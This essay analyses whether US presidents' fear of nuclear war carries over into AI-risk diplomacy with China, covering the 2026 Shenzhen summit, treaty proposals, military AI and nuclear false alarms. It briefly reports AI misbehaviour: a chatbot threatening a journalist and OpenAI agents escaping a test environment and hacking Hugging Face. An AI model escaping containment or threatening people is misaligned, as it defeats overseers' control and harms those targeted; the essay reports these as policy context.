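# Presidents' concern about nuclear war and whether it extends to AI risk in great-power talks

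## Nuclear danger, AI danger and presidential attention

On 19 November 2026 Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen, China. It was the first three-way meeting between leaders of the United States, China and Russia, according to PBS News' *3 takeaways from Trump, Xi and Putin's historic summit* (2026). In a short declaration, published in full in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), they reaffirmed that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". The declaration contains nothing about artificial intelligence. In separate talks the same day, however, Trump and Xi agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI, a loose term for agreed rules, according to *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), a report by the news aggregator BigGo Finance.

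Several American presidents have feared nuclear war and negotiated with rivals to make it less likely. It is unclear whether that kind of concern leads a president to treat AI as another danger to negotiate over, and Trump is the current case. Both subjects involve a powerful technology in which a few countries lead, but "nuclear danger" and "AI danger" each cover several different fears, and a president may well have one of them without the others.

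### Mass death and existential risk

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the term its usual meaning, and his *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2012) argued that such risks form a distinct category. Humanity will die out eventually, at the latest when the universe runs down, so Greaves argues in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that the catastrophe is extinction that comes too early. Bostrom also counts outcomes that people survive, such as a civilisation that collapses and never recovers, or one that reaches the height of its technology in a form that is bad beyond repair.

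Bostrom uses a thought experiment from the philosopher Derek Parfit to show how this differs from ordinary disaster. Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills everybody. He thought most people see a greater difference between peace and the first war than between the two wars. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was far greater, because the Earth may stay habitable for another billion years and only the second war would rule out a human future in that time.

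A president who fears nuclear war very probably shares most people's view of the danger. Fearing burned cities and millions of deaths within a day requires no theory about the far future. In July 1961, during the Berlin crisis, John F. Kennedy warned that a misjudgment could cause more devastation in a few hours than all earlier wars together, a line included in the Carnegie Endowment's collection of his remarks (2003). That September, he came closer to the philosophers' concern when he asked the United Nations to contemplate a day when "this planet may no longer be habitable", in a speech reproduced by the Miller Center. Even there, he traced the danger to accident, miscalculation and madness, which two governments can address together, and did not dwell on the billion years of future at stake.

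This matters for AI because which danger ranks higher depends on the measure. In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord estimated the chance of existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at 1 in 1,000 from nuclear war and 1 in 10 from unaligned AI, meaning AI whose aims do not match those of the people it affects. In an interview that Wiblin, Koehler and Harris published as *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures* (2020), he explained that he got the AI figure by combining two estimates. He thought it about 50% likely that people would create something more intelligent than humanity within the century, and about 20% likely that, if they did, they would fail to stay in charge of their future, which together give 1 in 10.

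In *The Precipice Revisited*, a February 2024 talk, Ord explained why his nuclear figure is low. Nobody knows of a scientific pathway from an all-out nuclear war with current arsenals to human extinction, or has a solid account of how such a war would permanently end civilisation.

These estimates are one author's guesses and are now historical. Ord told his interviewers that the numbers were subjective, that he meant them only as orders of magnitude, and that his chapters would not force a reader to accept them. The essay *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* raises the concern that readers will anchor on them anyway. In the 2024 talk, Ord judged that nuclear risk had risen and that some changes in AI had raised risk while others had lowered it, but he gave no new figures.

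Ord's figure of 1 in 1,000 is the chance that nuclear war ends humanity's future, so the chance of nuclear war itself could be much higher. For illustration, if the chance of an all-out nuclear war this century were 5%, and 2% of such wars would end humanity's future, the product would be 1 in 1,000. A president concerned about the number of deaths would focus on the 5%. By that measure nuclear war could easily outrank AI, and a president could accept all of Ord's numbers and still worry mostly about nuclear war.

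### Four dangers under one name

Officials and reporters use "AI risk" for at least four different things, and the Trump administration's vocabulary adds to the confusion. Since September 2026 it has used "super intelligence", or SI, to mean AI in general. The White House said that Xi had agreed to the term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Researchers use "superintelligence" more narrowly, for AI far beyond human ability. Trump and Xi discussed the subject in Shenzhen without going into a definition, if BigGo Finance is correct. A remark by Trump about the dangers of SI may therefore refer to almost any of the meanings below.

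Loss of control is the danger that an AI system pursues aims its makers did not intend and nobody can stop it. Ord's talk describes an early, harmless hint of this from 2023, when Microsoft released a search chatbot that produced threats of revenge against a journalist who had written a negative story about it. Ord thought the chatbot was simulating a character, not really seeking vengeance, and Microsoft soon curbed the behaviour. Still, the fault lay in the product rather than in a criminal's plan for it. A president alarmed by such a case would ask how companies train and test their models, and might not think about terrorists.

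When terrorists or criminals misuse a model, it does what its user wants, so a perfectly obedient model would make this danger worse. Ord's example is a language model that helps someone engineer a pathogen, which he discusses under pandemics, separately from unaligned AI. A president who worries about misuse may want tighter access, or models without the dangerous abilities, and still be content with ever more capable systems in trusted hands.

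Military AI can cause accidents even if no criminal misuses it and it has no aims of its own. For example, a program might misread a radar track, and a commander with minutes to decide might believe it. Joe Biden and Xi addressed a narrow part of this danger at their last meeting, in 2024, when they agreed that people, not AI, must control nuclear weapons. After Shenzhen, Trump's Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, described a broader understanding that neither side would launch a major military operation without a human involved. In *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, he added that this had "nothing to do with competition" between the two countries. Even if such a rule worked perfectly, it would not cover the models that companies train for civilian use, including those that most worry people who fear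 loss of control.

Falling behind a rival differs from the other dangers in the group because limits on AI can make it worse. In the same interview Bessent called Chinese models that hackers use in cyberattacks "dangerous" and concluded that American laboratories had to keep their lead, so his worry about misuse became a reason to go faster. Earlier that week the Commerce Department had moved to further restrict China's access to advanced AI chips. Ord's worry about racing is a reason to slow down, because developers in a hurry cut corners on safety. A president who fears losing the race may see caution about loss of control as the surest way to lose it. Analysts who spoke to ABC News for *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) described a risk that the two countries share and a competition that gets in the way of addressing it.

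Governments often treat these dangers together. For example, Stan (2026) reported in *‘Always under human control’* that China's readout (its own published account) of the September 2026 talks in Washington covered both joint prevention of the misuse of AI and the principle of human control. Those call for different measures, and a president could support one and care little about the other.

### What a president's attention can do

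A president who comes to care about one of these dangers has the plainest power over a summit's agenda. On the day of his September meeting with Xi, Trump announced that SI would be "a big topic of discussion" but that he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is" (Political Wire, *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails*, 2026). So a president can raise a subject and rule out movement on it at the same time. Yet by 26 September the White House had announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China that would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Officials had already been discussing guardrails with their Chinese counterparts while Trump publicly rejected guardrails (Roytburg, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, 2026). Apparently officials can prepare a good deal without a president's public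 enthusiasm, though it is hard to see them getting far against direct orders.

A president also tells negotiators what to seek. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026, and Trump would like to replace it with a better, more up-to-date agreement that China also joins, according to AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026). The president can also settle disagreements between departments. Bessent had differed openly with Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, over restrictions on AI chips. When asked about this after Shenzhen, Bessent said officials were "all committed to following President Trump's instructions". This power perhaps matters most for AI, because some departments would talk to China about shared dangers while others have the job of keeping China behind.

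Even when a president pays attention, specialists still have to write the terms, and until they do, a leader's phrase can mean very little. Neither side has explained how the understanding on military AI will work, as Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Bessent's wording doesn't specify what makes an operation "major", or whether an officer who approves a computer's list of targets in a few seconds counts as involved.

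Verification, in which each side checks that the other keeps an agreement, is also largely outside a president's control. It requires instruments and inspectors, as well as access that only the other government can grant.

Ratification is another obstacle, because the US Constitution requires the consent of two-thirds of the senators present for a treaty. A president can avoid the Senate by making a less formal agreement, but a successor can drop it just as easily. Even a ratified treaty may depend on who is president when it expires. In his first term, Trump intended to let New START lapse, as Ord recounts, but the incoming Biden administration renewed it at the last minute, using the only renewal the treaty allowed.

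The other side's interests also limit what a president's concern can achieve. AP puts China's arsenal at more than 600 warheads, against more than 5,000 each for the United States and Russia, so China has less reason to accept a cap. Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, an American advocacy group, told AP that the Shenzhen meeting could at best start a process leading to sustained talks. Trump offered few results when he spoke to reporters the next day, according to *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (Ordoñez, 2026).

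### Three things that leaders can agree on

A summit can produce arms control, risk reduction or only a political statement, and journalists do not always distinguish among the three.

Arms control means agreed limits on the number, type, testing or use of weapons, such as those in New START. Risk reduction covers measures such as hotlines and notifications, which make accidents and misreadings less likely without limiting any weapon. Jake Sullivan, Biden's National Security Advisor, made much the same distinction in remarks that appear in an essay for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA). He said arms control concerns how many weapons a country has and where it deploys them, while risk reduction is a set of practices for avoiding mistakes and miscalculation. The classic example of risk reduction followed the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Kennedy and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev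 had found communication so slow and dangerous during the crisis that they set up a direct line for written messages, and neither gave up any warheads for it. The AI safety channel that Trump and Xi agreed on in September 2026 is also risk reduction, because it does not restrict what either country can build.

A political statement is a jointly agreed text that sets no limits and creates no means of carrying it out. The Shenzhen declaration comes close to fitting that description exactly. Its fourth and last point contains the sentence about nuclear war and promises dialogue on nuclear risks and proliferation, but gives no date for the talks and no number of weapons. The first three points deal with reform of the United Nations, supplies of refined petroleum and the International Criminal Court. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin end historic summit* (2026), Jonathan Eyal of RUSI,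 a London think-tank, called Trump's gain "a photo opportunity he didn't need". That may be too harsh, since the promised dialogue could lead to something firmer. But a president gives up almost nothing by making a statement, so it is weak evidence of what the president fears. A hotline takes some effort and some trust. Accepting a limit on one's own weapons or AI means giving up something of value, and a president who did that for AI would have shown real concern about it.

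There are three main views on how far a president's concern about nuclear war extends to AI. The broadest is that it extends to AI in general, because a president who dreads one technology that could kill on a vast scale will want an understanding with rivals about another. A narrower view is that it extends only to AI in weapons and in nuclear command and control, the people, sensors, communications and procedures through which leaders order or withhold the use of nuclear weapons. The sceptical view is that it does not extend to AI at all, and that a president can sincerely fear nuclear war while treating AI as a race to win.

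## The case that nuclear concern extends to AI

Most people who argue that a president's nuclear concern extends to AI want Trump to make a deal with Xi. They bring up his worry about nuclear war, his taste for bargaining or his wish for a Nobel Peace Prize because they hope one of these will persuade him. That hope gives them a reason to be generous about his motives. They also disagree considerably about what the two presidents should sign.

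### What the proposals ask for

Jason Hausenloy, an independent AI safety researcher, made an ambitious version of this case in RealClearWire's *The AI Deal of the Century?* (2025). He wants the United States to make sure that nobody builds superintelligence, in the researchers' sense. His deal would let countries keep racing to build narrow systems for drug discovery or even drone warfare, and he thinks the United States should compete vigorously in that race. A president who took this advice would negotiate about the most advanced laboratories but not about military drones, which is nearly the opposite of the view that nuclear concern extends only to weapons. Sanders (2026), the senator from Vermont, went further in a social media post four days before Xi's September visit to Washington, calling for a treaty that would ban superintelligence and pause all advanced AI development.

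Otto Barten of the non-profit Existential Risk Observatory proposed a Conditional AI Safety Treaty in TIME in November 2024, ten days after Trump's election. The signatories, including at least the United States and China, would halt potentially unsafe training within their borders once public AI safety institutes judged that AI had come too close to loss of control. A laboratory could still develop a general-purpose system if it showed a regulator that the risk of loss of control was below, say, 0.002% a year, which Barten gives as the accepted safety threshold for nuclear reactors.

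That threshold is 1 chance in 50,000. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, has put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%, according to *Trump and Xi Jinping would both win the Nobel Peace Prize* (Ma, 2026). Spread evenly over ten years, 10% is about 1% a year, or roughly 500 times Barten's limit. Barten's limit applies to a single model, though, while Hubinger's estimate covers AI as a whole. Still, regulators who shared Hubinger's view would probably stop a lot of AI work.

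Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, turned the idea into a list of treaty provisions. The treaty would cover any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Safety institutes would test these models during development, and auditors would examine the developers' security and management. If an institute found an unacceptable risk, the government concerned would have to make sure development paused. Ideally, the rules would also apply to military models.

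Salvador (2026) made a much milder recommendation in *President Trump's AI Leadership is winning support*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think-tank allied with Trump. He wanted the American and Chinese governments to agree by September on ways to keep powerful models from terrorists and on standards for acceptable use. He was writing in the week of Trump's May visit to Beijing, after Trump had mentioned possible guardrails on AI in biological, nuclear, cyber and other areas. Salvador cited a poll in which 77% of respondents supported a deal with China to stop terrorists from using AI for cyberattacks or biological weapons, and 9% opposed one. But few people would object to stopping terrorists, so the poll does little to measure support for limits on American laboratories.

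In a February 2026 essay in the newsletter Nonzero, Robert Wright asks, without drafting any terms, whether Trump might end up having a stabilising influence on the AI revolution. He thinks this is possible if three assumptions hold. The first is that AI safety requires cooperation with China, which he thinks it does because a pathogen designed with any country's AI could reach the United States. The second is that Trump is flexible enough to reverse himself on international governance. The third is that an AI calamity frightens the public, ideally without killing many people.

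### The argument in six premises

None of these writers sets out a complete argument from nuclear fear to an AI agreement. Hausenloy comes closest. He attributes Trump's diplomatic achievements to scepticism about endless wars, "worry about nuclear-scale threats" and a liking for direct talks between two leaders. Wright does not appeal to nuclear fear at all. But with pieces from each of them, and from others who wrote in 2026, the argument has six premises:

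1. The president truly fears catastrophe.
2. The president fears destruction on that scale, whatever its cause.
3. The president believes that AI could cause it.
4. The president thinks that the rival shares the danger.
5. The president's attention turns into instructions and terms.
6. Terms exist that each side can check.

Premises 1 to 3 are about the president's thinking, and if all three are true, nuclear concern extends to AI. For that concern to lead to an agreement, the other three must be true as well. A president could also sign an agreement without any fear, for example to win a prize, so a signed deal would not by itself prove the broad view right.

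### From the bomb to AI

People who hold this view mostly assume that Trump fears catastrophe. Hausenloy mentions Trump's nuclear worry in half a sentence and offers no evidence that it runs deeper than Trump's wish to be seen as a peacemaker. But Trump seems relaxed about some nuclear dangers. Hayward (2026) argued in *How Donald Trump learned to stop worrying and love nuclear proliferation* that Trump would rather see more countries get atomic weapons than protect them for free. A person could consistently fear a war between great powers and not mind a few more small arsenals, but most people who dread nuclear war dread both.

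The next step relies on an analogy between AI and nuclear weapons. Sanders argues that Trump and Xi must negotiate to stop AI from acting outside human control, just as Ronald Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev negotiated to prevent a nuclear war. In May 2026 a commentary in The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, compared the same two pairs of leaders and called AI an "equally potentially cataclysmic" problem. The comparison has been respectable among scientists for some time. Asia Research Institute's *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* (2026) cites the 2023 statement in which a group of scientists and public figures ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

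Advocates can use the nuclear analogy to urge a president to worry about AI as well as nuclear war, or as a model for AI policy. Maness (2026), in *Nuclear Weapons Policy Taught Us How to Control Existential Technology*, used it as a model and urged the government to apply the lessons of nuclear policy to AI. A day later, Moratto (2026), in *Why the nuclear analogy is wrong for artificial intelligence*, objected that a balance of power will not bring AI to a "plateau". The objection has some merit, because once two countries can each destroy the other after being attacked, extra warheads add little and both can stop building them. Better AI models may keep adding to a country's power, so neither side has a natural point at which to stop.

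A president could accept this policy objection and still be afraid. I think a psychological objection is more damaging: people have seen what a nuclear weapon does to a city but have never seen an AI catastrophe.

Wright's calamity is meant to fill that gap. A possible mild version occurred in July 2026, when a group of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Many people in the industry saw it as a warning shot, according to *Trump’s Nobel dream could be a global AI safety net*, published that September by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think-tank. In 2024 Barten wrote that the proposed treaty would leave all current AI alone because it was far below the level at which people might lose control. The incident makes that harder to claim about today's AI.

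Barten inferred Trump's beliefs about AI partly from the people around Trump. He named Ivanka Trump and Elon Musk, both of whom he thought took the danger seriously, and added that Trump had expressed concern too. *Trump is betting his presidency on AI. Can he sell it?* (Smith, 2025) gives an example from 2024, when Trump worried aloud that a deepfake, a convincing fake recording, could start a nuclear war. In the same conversation, Trump concluded that the United States had to take the lead over China. Being impressed by AI can lead to concern about its dangers or to a push to get ahead of China. By September 2026, Trump was calling alarm about AI a "sick conspiracy", as The New Daily's *Trump* (2026) reported, so anyone who holds the broad view has to explain why we should believe what he says about nuclear weapons but not his dismissal of alarm about AI.

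### A danger the rival shares

Even if Trump came to fear AI, cooperation with China would also require him to think that Xi had reason to fear it. Mark Beall, a former Pentagon director of AI strategy, argued in Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (2026) that the two governments don't need to trust each other, because each has a selfish reason to cooperate. In his view, an AI threat from a Chinese company endangers Beijing, just as one from an American company endangers Washington.

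Beall calls his plan a "competition floor". The United States would compete without restraint above the floor and tighten its export controls, while the two governments would coordinate below it on the risks of weaponised and runaway AI. He asked the May summit only for one sentence in a joint statement acknowledging the shared risk, and for an official on each side with the authority to build the rest.

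A commentary from the Daily Caller News Foundation, a conservative news organisation, went further and argued that the Chinese do not want superintelligence but "fear they need it to compete". The value of direct talks depends on whether that is true. If each side would gladly stop as long as the other did, they mainly need to reassure each other, and their leaders can do a lot of that by meeting in person. Talks are worth much less if each side would still prefer to be the only one with superintelligence, because each would then have a reason to cheat on any agreement, and only inspections and penalties could enforce it. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, described a mixture of the two in the interview that Ma reported, saying that both countries worry the other will get superintelligence first and that neither should risk losing control of AI in order to win.

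Beall's own article contains a good objection. In Beijing, he reminded a Chinese counterpart that the Americans and Soviets took more than a decade to build towards nuclear coordination after the Cuban missile crisis. The counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union." Someone who remembers the Cold War that way may expect to lose by agreeing to manage a shared danger. Beall's hosts also complained about export controls before they asked to talk about managed risk, which makes it difficult to tell concern from bargaining. Feng (2026), in *Donald Trump’s Nuclear Dream Plays Right Into China’s Hands*, argues that Beijing uses the promise of nuclear talks, and the threat to withdraw from them, to extract concessions from Washington.

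### Ambition and the Nobel Peace Prize

People who hold this view say most about how a president's attention could lead to an agreement, and on this point they rely more on his ambition than on his fear. They usually argue that Trump badly wants a Nobel Peace Prize and that an AI deal with China could win him one. Hausenloy made this argument in 2025. Salvador put it in the title of his article and noted that Trump was then the favorite in prediction markets. In September 2026 Altman told *Fortune*, in an interview reported by Ma, that he thought Trump and Xi would share the prize if they could agree on something that "should be easy to agree to".

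Altman thought the pact could fit on one page. It would set rules on development, testing and the monitoring of alignment standards that both countries had to meet before anyone went ahead. The two governments, or an international body, would enforce the rules and keep anyone from gaining a large lead. He doubted that a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system keeps upgrading itself, would be enough. Altman runs one of the companies that the pact would bind, and it would also bind his competitors, so he is not a neutral judge of how easy it would be.

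The Lowy Institute article makes the fullest case for the prize as an incentive. It holds that Trump's wish for a Nobel already motivated his attempts in 2025 to broker peace between Russia and Ukraine and between Israel and Hamas. It advises Australia and other countries to flatter Trump, praise his dealmaking and mention the prize in public. It also explains why he might see little sacrifice in the deal. American export controls limit the computing power available to Chinese laboratories, which are widely thought to depend on distillation, or training their models on the outputs of stronger American ones. If so, slowing the American frontier would slow the Chinese one too, and Trump could look magnanimous without giving up any of the American lead.

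This argument is clever, but if Chinese progress really depends on American progress, the United States could slow both without an agreement with China. If the dependence is only partial, a deal has a downside for the United States, and the officials whose job is to keep China behind will tell the president so.

Wanting the prize is also a weak guide to what a president would sign. Trump's peacemaking attempts in 2025 "weren't exactly raging successes", as the Lowy Institute article concedes, and a leader who wants recognition may care more about the ceremony than the terms. Feng thinks a nuclear treaty could bring Trump closer to a Nobel, so the same ambition might keep him working on warheads instead of AI. The prize doesn't require a treaty, either. Gorbachev won it in 1990 for his part in changing East-West relations, and The Cipher Brief recalls that he always regarded his failure to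 reach a deal with Reagan at their 1986 Reykjavik summit as personal.

Wright argues instead that Trump will follow his approval rating, as when the administration began to wind down its immigration operation in Minneapolis after it proved unpopular. On this view, Trump would listen if AI frightened voters badly enough and someone offered a policy that would calm them. Just before the September summit, Marcus (2026) similarly predicted in *President Trump’s Date With Destiny?* that falling share prices, falling polls and the loss of old allies might change Trump's mind on AI. I find this more plausible than a conversion through nuclear fear, but a president who takes up a deal because it is popular can drop it when it stops being popular. A reader of Marcus's post objected that China should take nothing seriously short of a signed treaty that also binds later administrations.

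In either case, others have to do the work after the leaders go home. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Trump, Xi, and Putin's nuclear moment* (2026), published the day before the Shenzhen meeting, explains that in the nuclear field leaders have to give clear directives, and then diplomats, political officials and military experts from all sides have to keep talking about a range of security concerns. By the paper's account, an order to begin such talks would have been a significant outcome in itself. Most of the AI proposals skip this stage and go more or less directly from a willing president to a finished deal.

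### Terms that can be checked

The last premise is the most technical. Its supporters rely on the fact that training a leading model takes large data centres full of advanced chips, which are hard to hide. Hausenloy proposes tracking the data centres by their enormous power consumption and putting location trackers on all AI chips. Scholefield and colleagues would also use reports from chip sellers and cloud companies, satellite images, customs data and inspections. They point out that the Chemical Weapons Convention already allows inspections of a country that other members suspect of cheating.

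It is easier to locate a data centre than to determine whether the model inside is dangerous. The treaty depends on determining this, because its halt begins only when AI comes too close to loss of control. Scholefield and colleagues acknowledge that testing is an immature science, and they quote the British institute's view that its tests cannot certify a system as safe. Compute is easier to measure, but the proposals they reviewed set thresholds for regulation anywhere from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a ten-thousandfold range. They also note that China has no official national safety institute, although Barten's original article listed it among the countries that had set one up. They rely on earlier research that found five Chinese institutions which together do similar work.

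Another difficulty with a ban on superintelligence is that the parties would have to agree on what they were banning. Malo Bourgon leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies extreme risks from AI. In the Clearer Thinking podcast episode *Could an international agreement protect us from dangerous AI?* (2026), he described superintelligence as an AI system better than any human at every cognitive task, but said he didn't think there was one standard definition. Negotiators could probably agree on his description quickly, but an inspector could not use it to decide which training run to stop.

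To enforce the deal, Hausenloy would have Trump threaten targeted cyberattacks on the offending data centres if China or anyone else broke it. Yet Hausenloy wants a deal partly to avoid a new Cold War in which data centres become missile targets and cyberweapons become a step towards wider conflict. A president who feared nuclear war might well hesitate to make that threat against a nuclear power, so the threat becomes less credible the more Hausenloy is right about Trump's fears.

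Some sympathetic observers expect less than the proposals ask for, partly for reasons like these. In *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal*, Campbell (2026) thought a sweeping agreement to slow AI was unlikely but saw a possible opening for cooperation on AI's most dangerous risks. *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), from Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, suggests that agreements may be easier to reach where AI and nuclear weapons overlap than elsewhere in either field.

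## The case that it extends only to military and weapons-related AI

If agreements are easier where AI and nuclear weapons overlap, a president's concern may be limited to that overlap. On this view, a president who fears nuclear war worries about AI only when it could start such a war or help someone obtain a weapon. That president would negotiate over a program that reads missile-warning data but leave decisions about the next civilian model to the company that makes it.

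Talks might be limited to military AI because Trump fears war and little else, or because negotiators can't agree on anything else. A deal on military AI alone would therefore not show whether he was indifferent to loss of control over AI or merely unable to get terms on it. Most people who recommend narrow talks base their case on what negotiators could agree to and say little about what Trump fears.

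### Why military AI looks easier

In *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026), Jacob Stokes and Daniel Remler of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think-tank, call military AI the "most tractable issue" for the two governments. They reach this conclusion largely by ruling out other issues. Distrust over COVID-19 and over China's surveillance of dissidents complicates any talks on misuse. American and Chinese companies compete for the same markets, and the two political systems differ on how to handle the social disruption that AI brings. On military AI, however, both governments want to avoid an accidental war.

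Stokes and Remler wanted Trump to reaffirm human control of nuclear weapons, as Biden and Xi had done in 2024, and then have experts work out what it means in practice. They would also extend the talks to conventional weapons. An AI system might launch a cyberattack against the wrong target, for example, or one country's drone ship might collide with another's. The affected government would have to decide quickly whether the incident was an accident or an attack, and it would decide better if the two militaries had already discussed such cases. Stokes and Remler think reducing risks in this way is more realistic than limiting military technology.

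Chatham House's *Xi and Trump won't discuss China's growing nuclear arsenal* (2026), which the British think-tank published just before the May summit in Beijing, recommends discussing AI for a different reason. China had refused to discuss the size of its arsenal, the usual subject of nuclear talks. Either government could instead share its analysis of how a particular AI system might lead to nuclear escalation, and the other could correct any mistakes. They could also plan and rehearse how to communicate in an emergency caused by an AI error, and perhaps set up an "AI hotline". The two governments would be discussing AI in order to start a nuclear conversation that one side would otherwise decline, which is almost the reverse of extending a concern about nuclear war to AI.

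The Nuclear Threat Initiative's chief executive made four proposals for the same summit (Wormuth, in *NTI CEO Christine Wormuth on Opportunities to Strengthen Security Through Cooperation*). She called for joint work against the misuse of biotechnology, a lasting dialogue on nuclear risks, and closer cooperation against nuclear terrorism. She also wanted every nuclear-armed state to conduct "fail-safe" reviews, in which a country checks its own weapons for ways they could be used by accident or mistake. A country can do this alone, without admitting foreign inspectors. AI comes up in three of the four proposals, each time as something that worsens a nuclear or biological danger. Wormuth noted that Trump had expressed a strong interest in nuclear and biological risks, and she did not ask him to take up a new concern.

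### How AI could help start a nuclear war

The five nuclear powers that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises are all considering AI for their nuclear operations, according to the European Leadership Network (2025). Their equipment is ageing, they want the benefits of new technology, and they fear falling behind one another. Hardly anyone proposes letting a program launch missiles. The more realistic danger lies earlier, when sensors detect something, analysts judge whether it is real, and commanders tell a leader what they think is happening.

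The obvious danger is a false warning. *Global Governance of the AI Nuclear Nexus*, a paper by Mennesson and Harjani published by RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, explains that AI systems for detecting nuclear attacks have little data to learn from. Nobody has recordings of a large nuclear attack, so developers have to rely on simulations, and a system that does well in a simulation may fail in reality. An enemy could also tamper with the training data, and the damage might stay hidden until a crisis.

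Even a very accurate warning system would produce mostly false alarms, because nuclear attacks are so rare. Suppose a program checks for an attack once a minute and gives a false alarm once in every million checks. A year has about 526,000 minutes, so the program would raise a false alarm roughly every two years. If it had been running since the end of 1945, it would have raised about forty false alarms over a period with no nuclear attacks.

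The people who receive the alarm may trust it too much. Mennesson and Harjani point out that a model's recommendation can look more objective than a colleague's opinion, especially to someone under pressure. An operator who has seen the program work reliably in routine conditions will find it hard to doubt it in a crisis.

Operators also have very little time. A land-based missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, and one from a submarine can arrive much sooner. Faster analysis could give people longer to think, but a military that fears a surprise attack may use the minutes it gains to respond sooner, particularly if it believes its rival is doing the same. Officers would then have less time for a second opinion or a telephone call, so a false warning they would once have caught may reach the leader as fact.

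### The false alarm of 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning computer reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. US-Soviet relations were very bad because a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer in the bunker near Moscow that received the satellite data, had to judge the alarm and report to his superiors, but had no authority to launch anything. He reported a malfunction.

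He had reasons to doubt the warning, though he later admitted he had not been certain. An American first strike would probably have involved hundreds of missiles, not five. He did not fully trust the new satellite system, and ground radar showed nothing. Investigators later concluded that the satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for the flames of missile engines.

The Soviet Union already left the decision to retaliate to people, not computers, so a rule that covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, like the one Biden and Xi affirmed, would have changed nothing on the night of Petrov's false alarm. The incident therefore doesn't prove that such a rule works. The rule would also allow a government to replace Petrov with a program, as long as a person still gave the final order. That person might then have received a high-confidence report of five incoming missiles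 with no mention of anyone's doubts.

Broader wording would keep a human in Petrov's post. Since 2022 the United States, Britain and France have promised human involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use, and his job was to inform such a decision. According to the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, the Trump administration repeated the core of that promise in May 2026, telling members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty that it would keep a human "in the loop" in all cases. So Trump's government has a written position on this one point, and it goes further than the wording Biden agreed with Xi.

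Even the broader rule would only keep a human in Petrov's post. A different officer, with more faith in the computer, could have passed the alarm up the chain and still complied with the rule. Petrov doubted the alarm because he knew the system's weaknesses, had a second source to compare it with, and had a few minutes to think. A useful agreement would have to provide for those conditions, for example by requiring independent sensors or training crews on false alarms.

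AI might also have helped Petrov, by recognising the reflected sunlight and never raising the alarm. And it is far from certain that a different report from him would have led to war, since his superiors could also have waited for the radar.

### The vote at the United Nations

On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence*, which is governments' main attempt to write a rule for all nuclear powers. The Assembly demands that people keep control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI. It urges nuclear states to publish policies confirming that such systems will not start a decision to use nuclear weapons on their own. It also warns of hallucinations (confident but false outputs), shortened response times and accidental or unauthorised use.

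The resolution is not binding. When Mexico introduced it in committee, its delegate assured the other states that it had no budgetary cost and proposed no new mechanism or process (United Nations, *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting*, 2025). The only firm follow-up was a place on the Assembly's agenda for 2026.

It passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. None of the nine nuclear-armed states voted for it. The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted against, while China, India and Pakistan abstained.

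Their stated reasons were fairly modest. In France's *Explanation of vote* (2025), delivered also for Britain and the United States, the three countries complained that the text did not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits of AI, then restated their commitment to human control. In the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025), India's delegate similarly said that humans would take India's decisions on nuclear use, but that the concepts needed more work and states should not stigmatise a whole technology. RSIS reports that Russia thought it premature for the Assembly to discuss the matter before the nuclear powers had done so among themselves. Pakistan objected that the text left out risks outside command systems and differences in how nuclear states run those systems.

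The complaint about benefits has some merit. Switzerland, which voted for the resolution, also thought the text could have explained better how AI might reduce the risk of nuclear war. But Egypt's delegate regretted that the draft had given up much of its ambition to win agreement, and that the nuclear states still did not support it. Mennesson and Harjani suspect that those states wanted to keep even a non-binding text from creating expectations about their conduct. That seems right, because the nuclear powers accept human control when they choose the wording but resist when other countries choose it.

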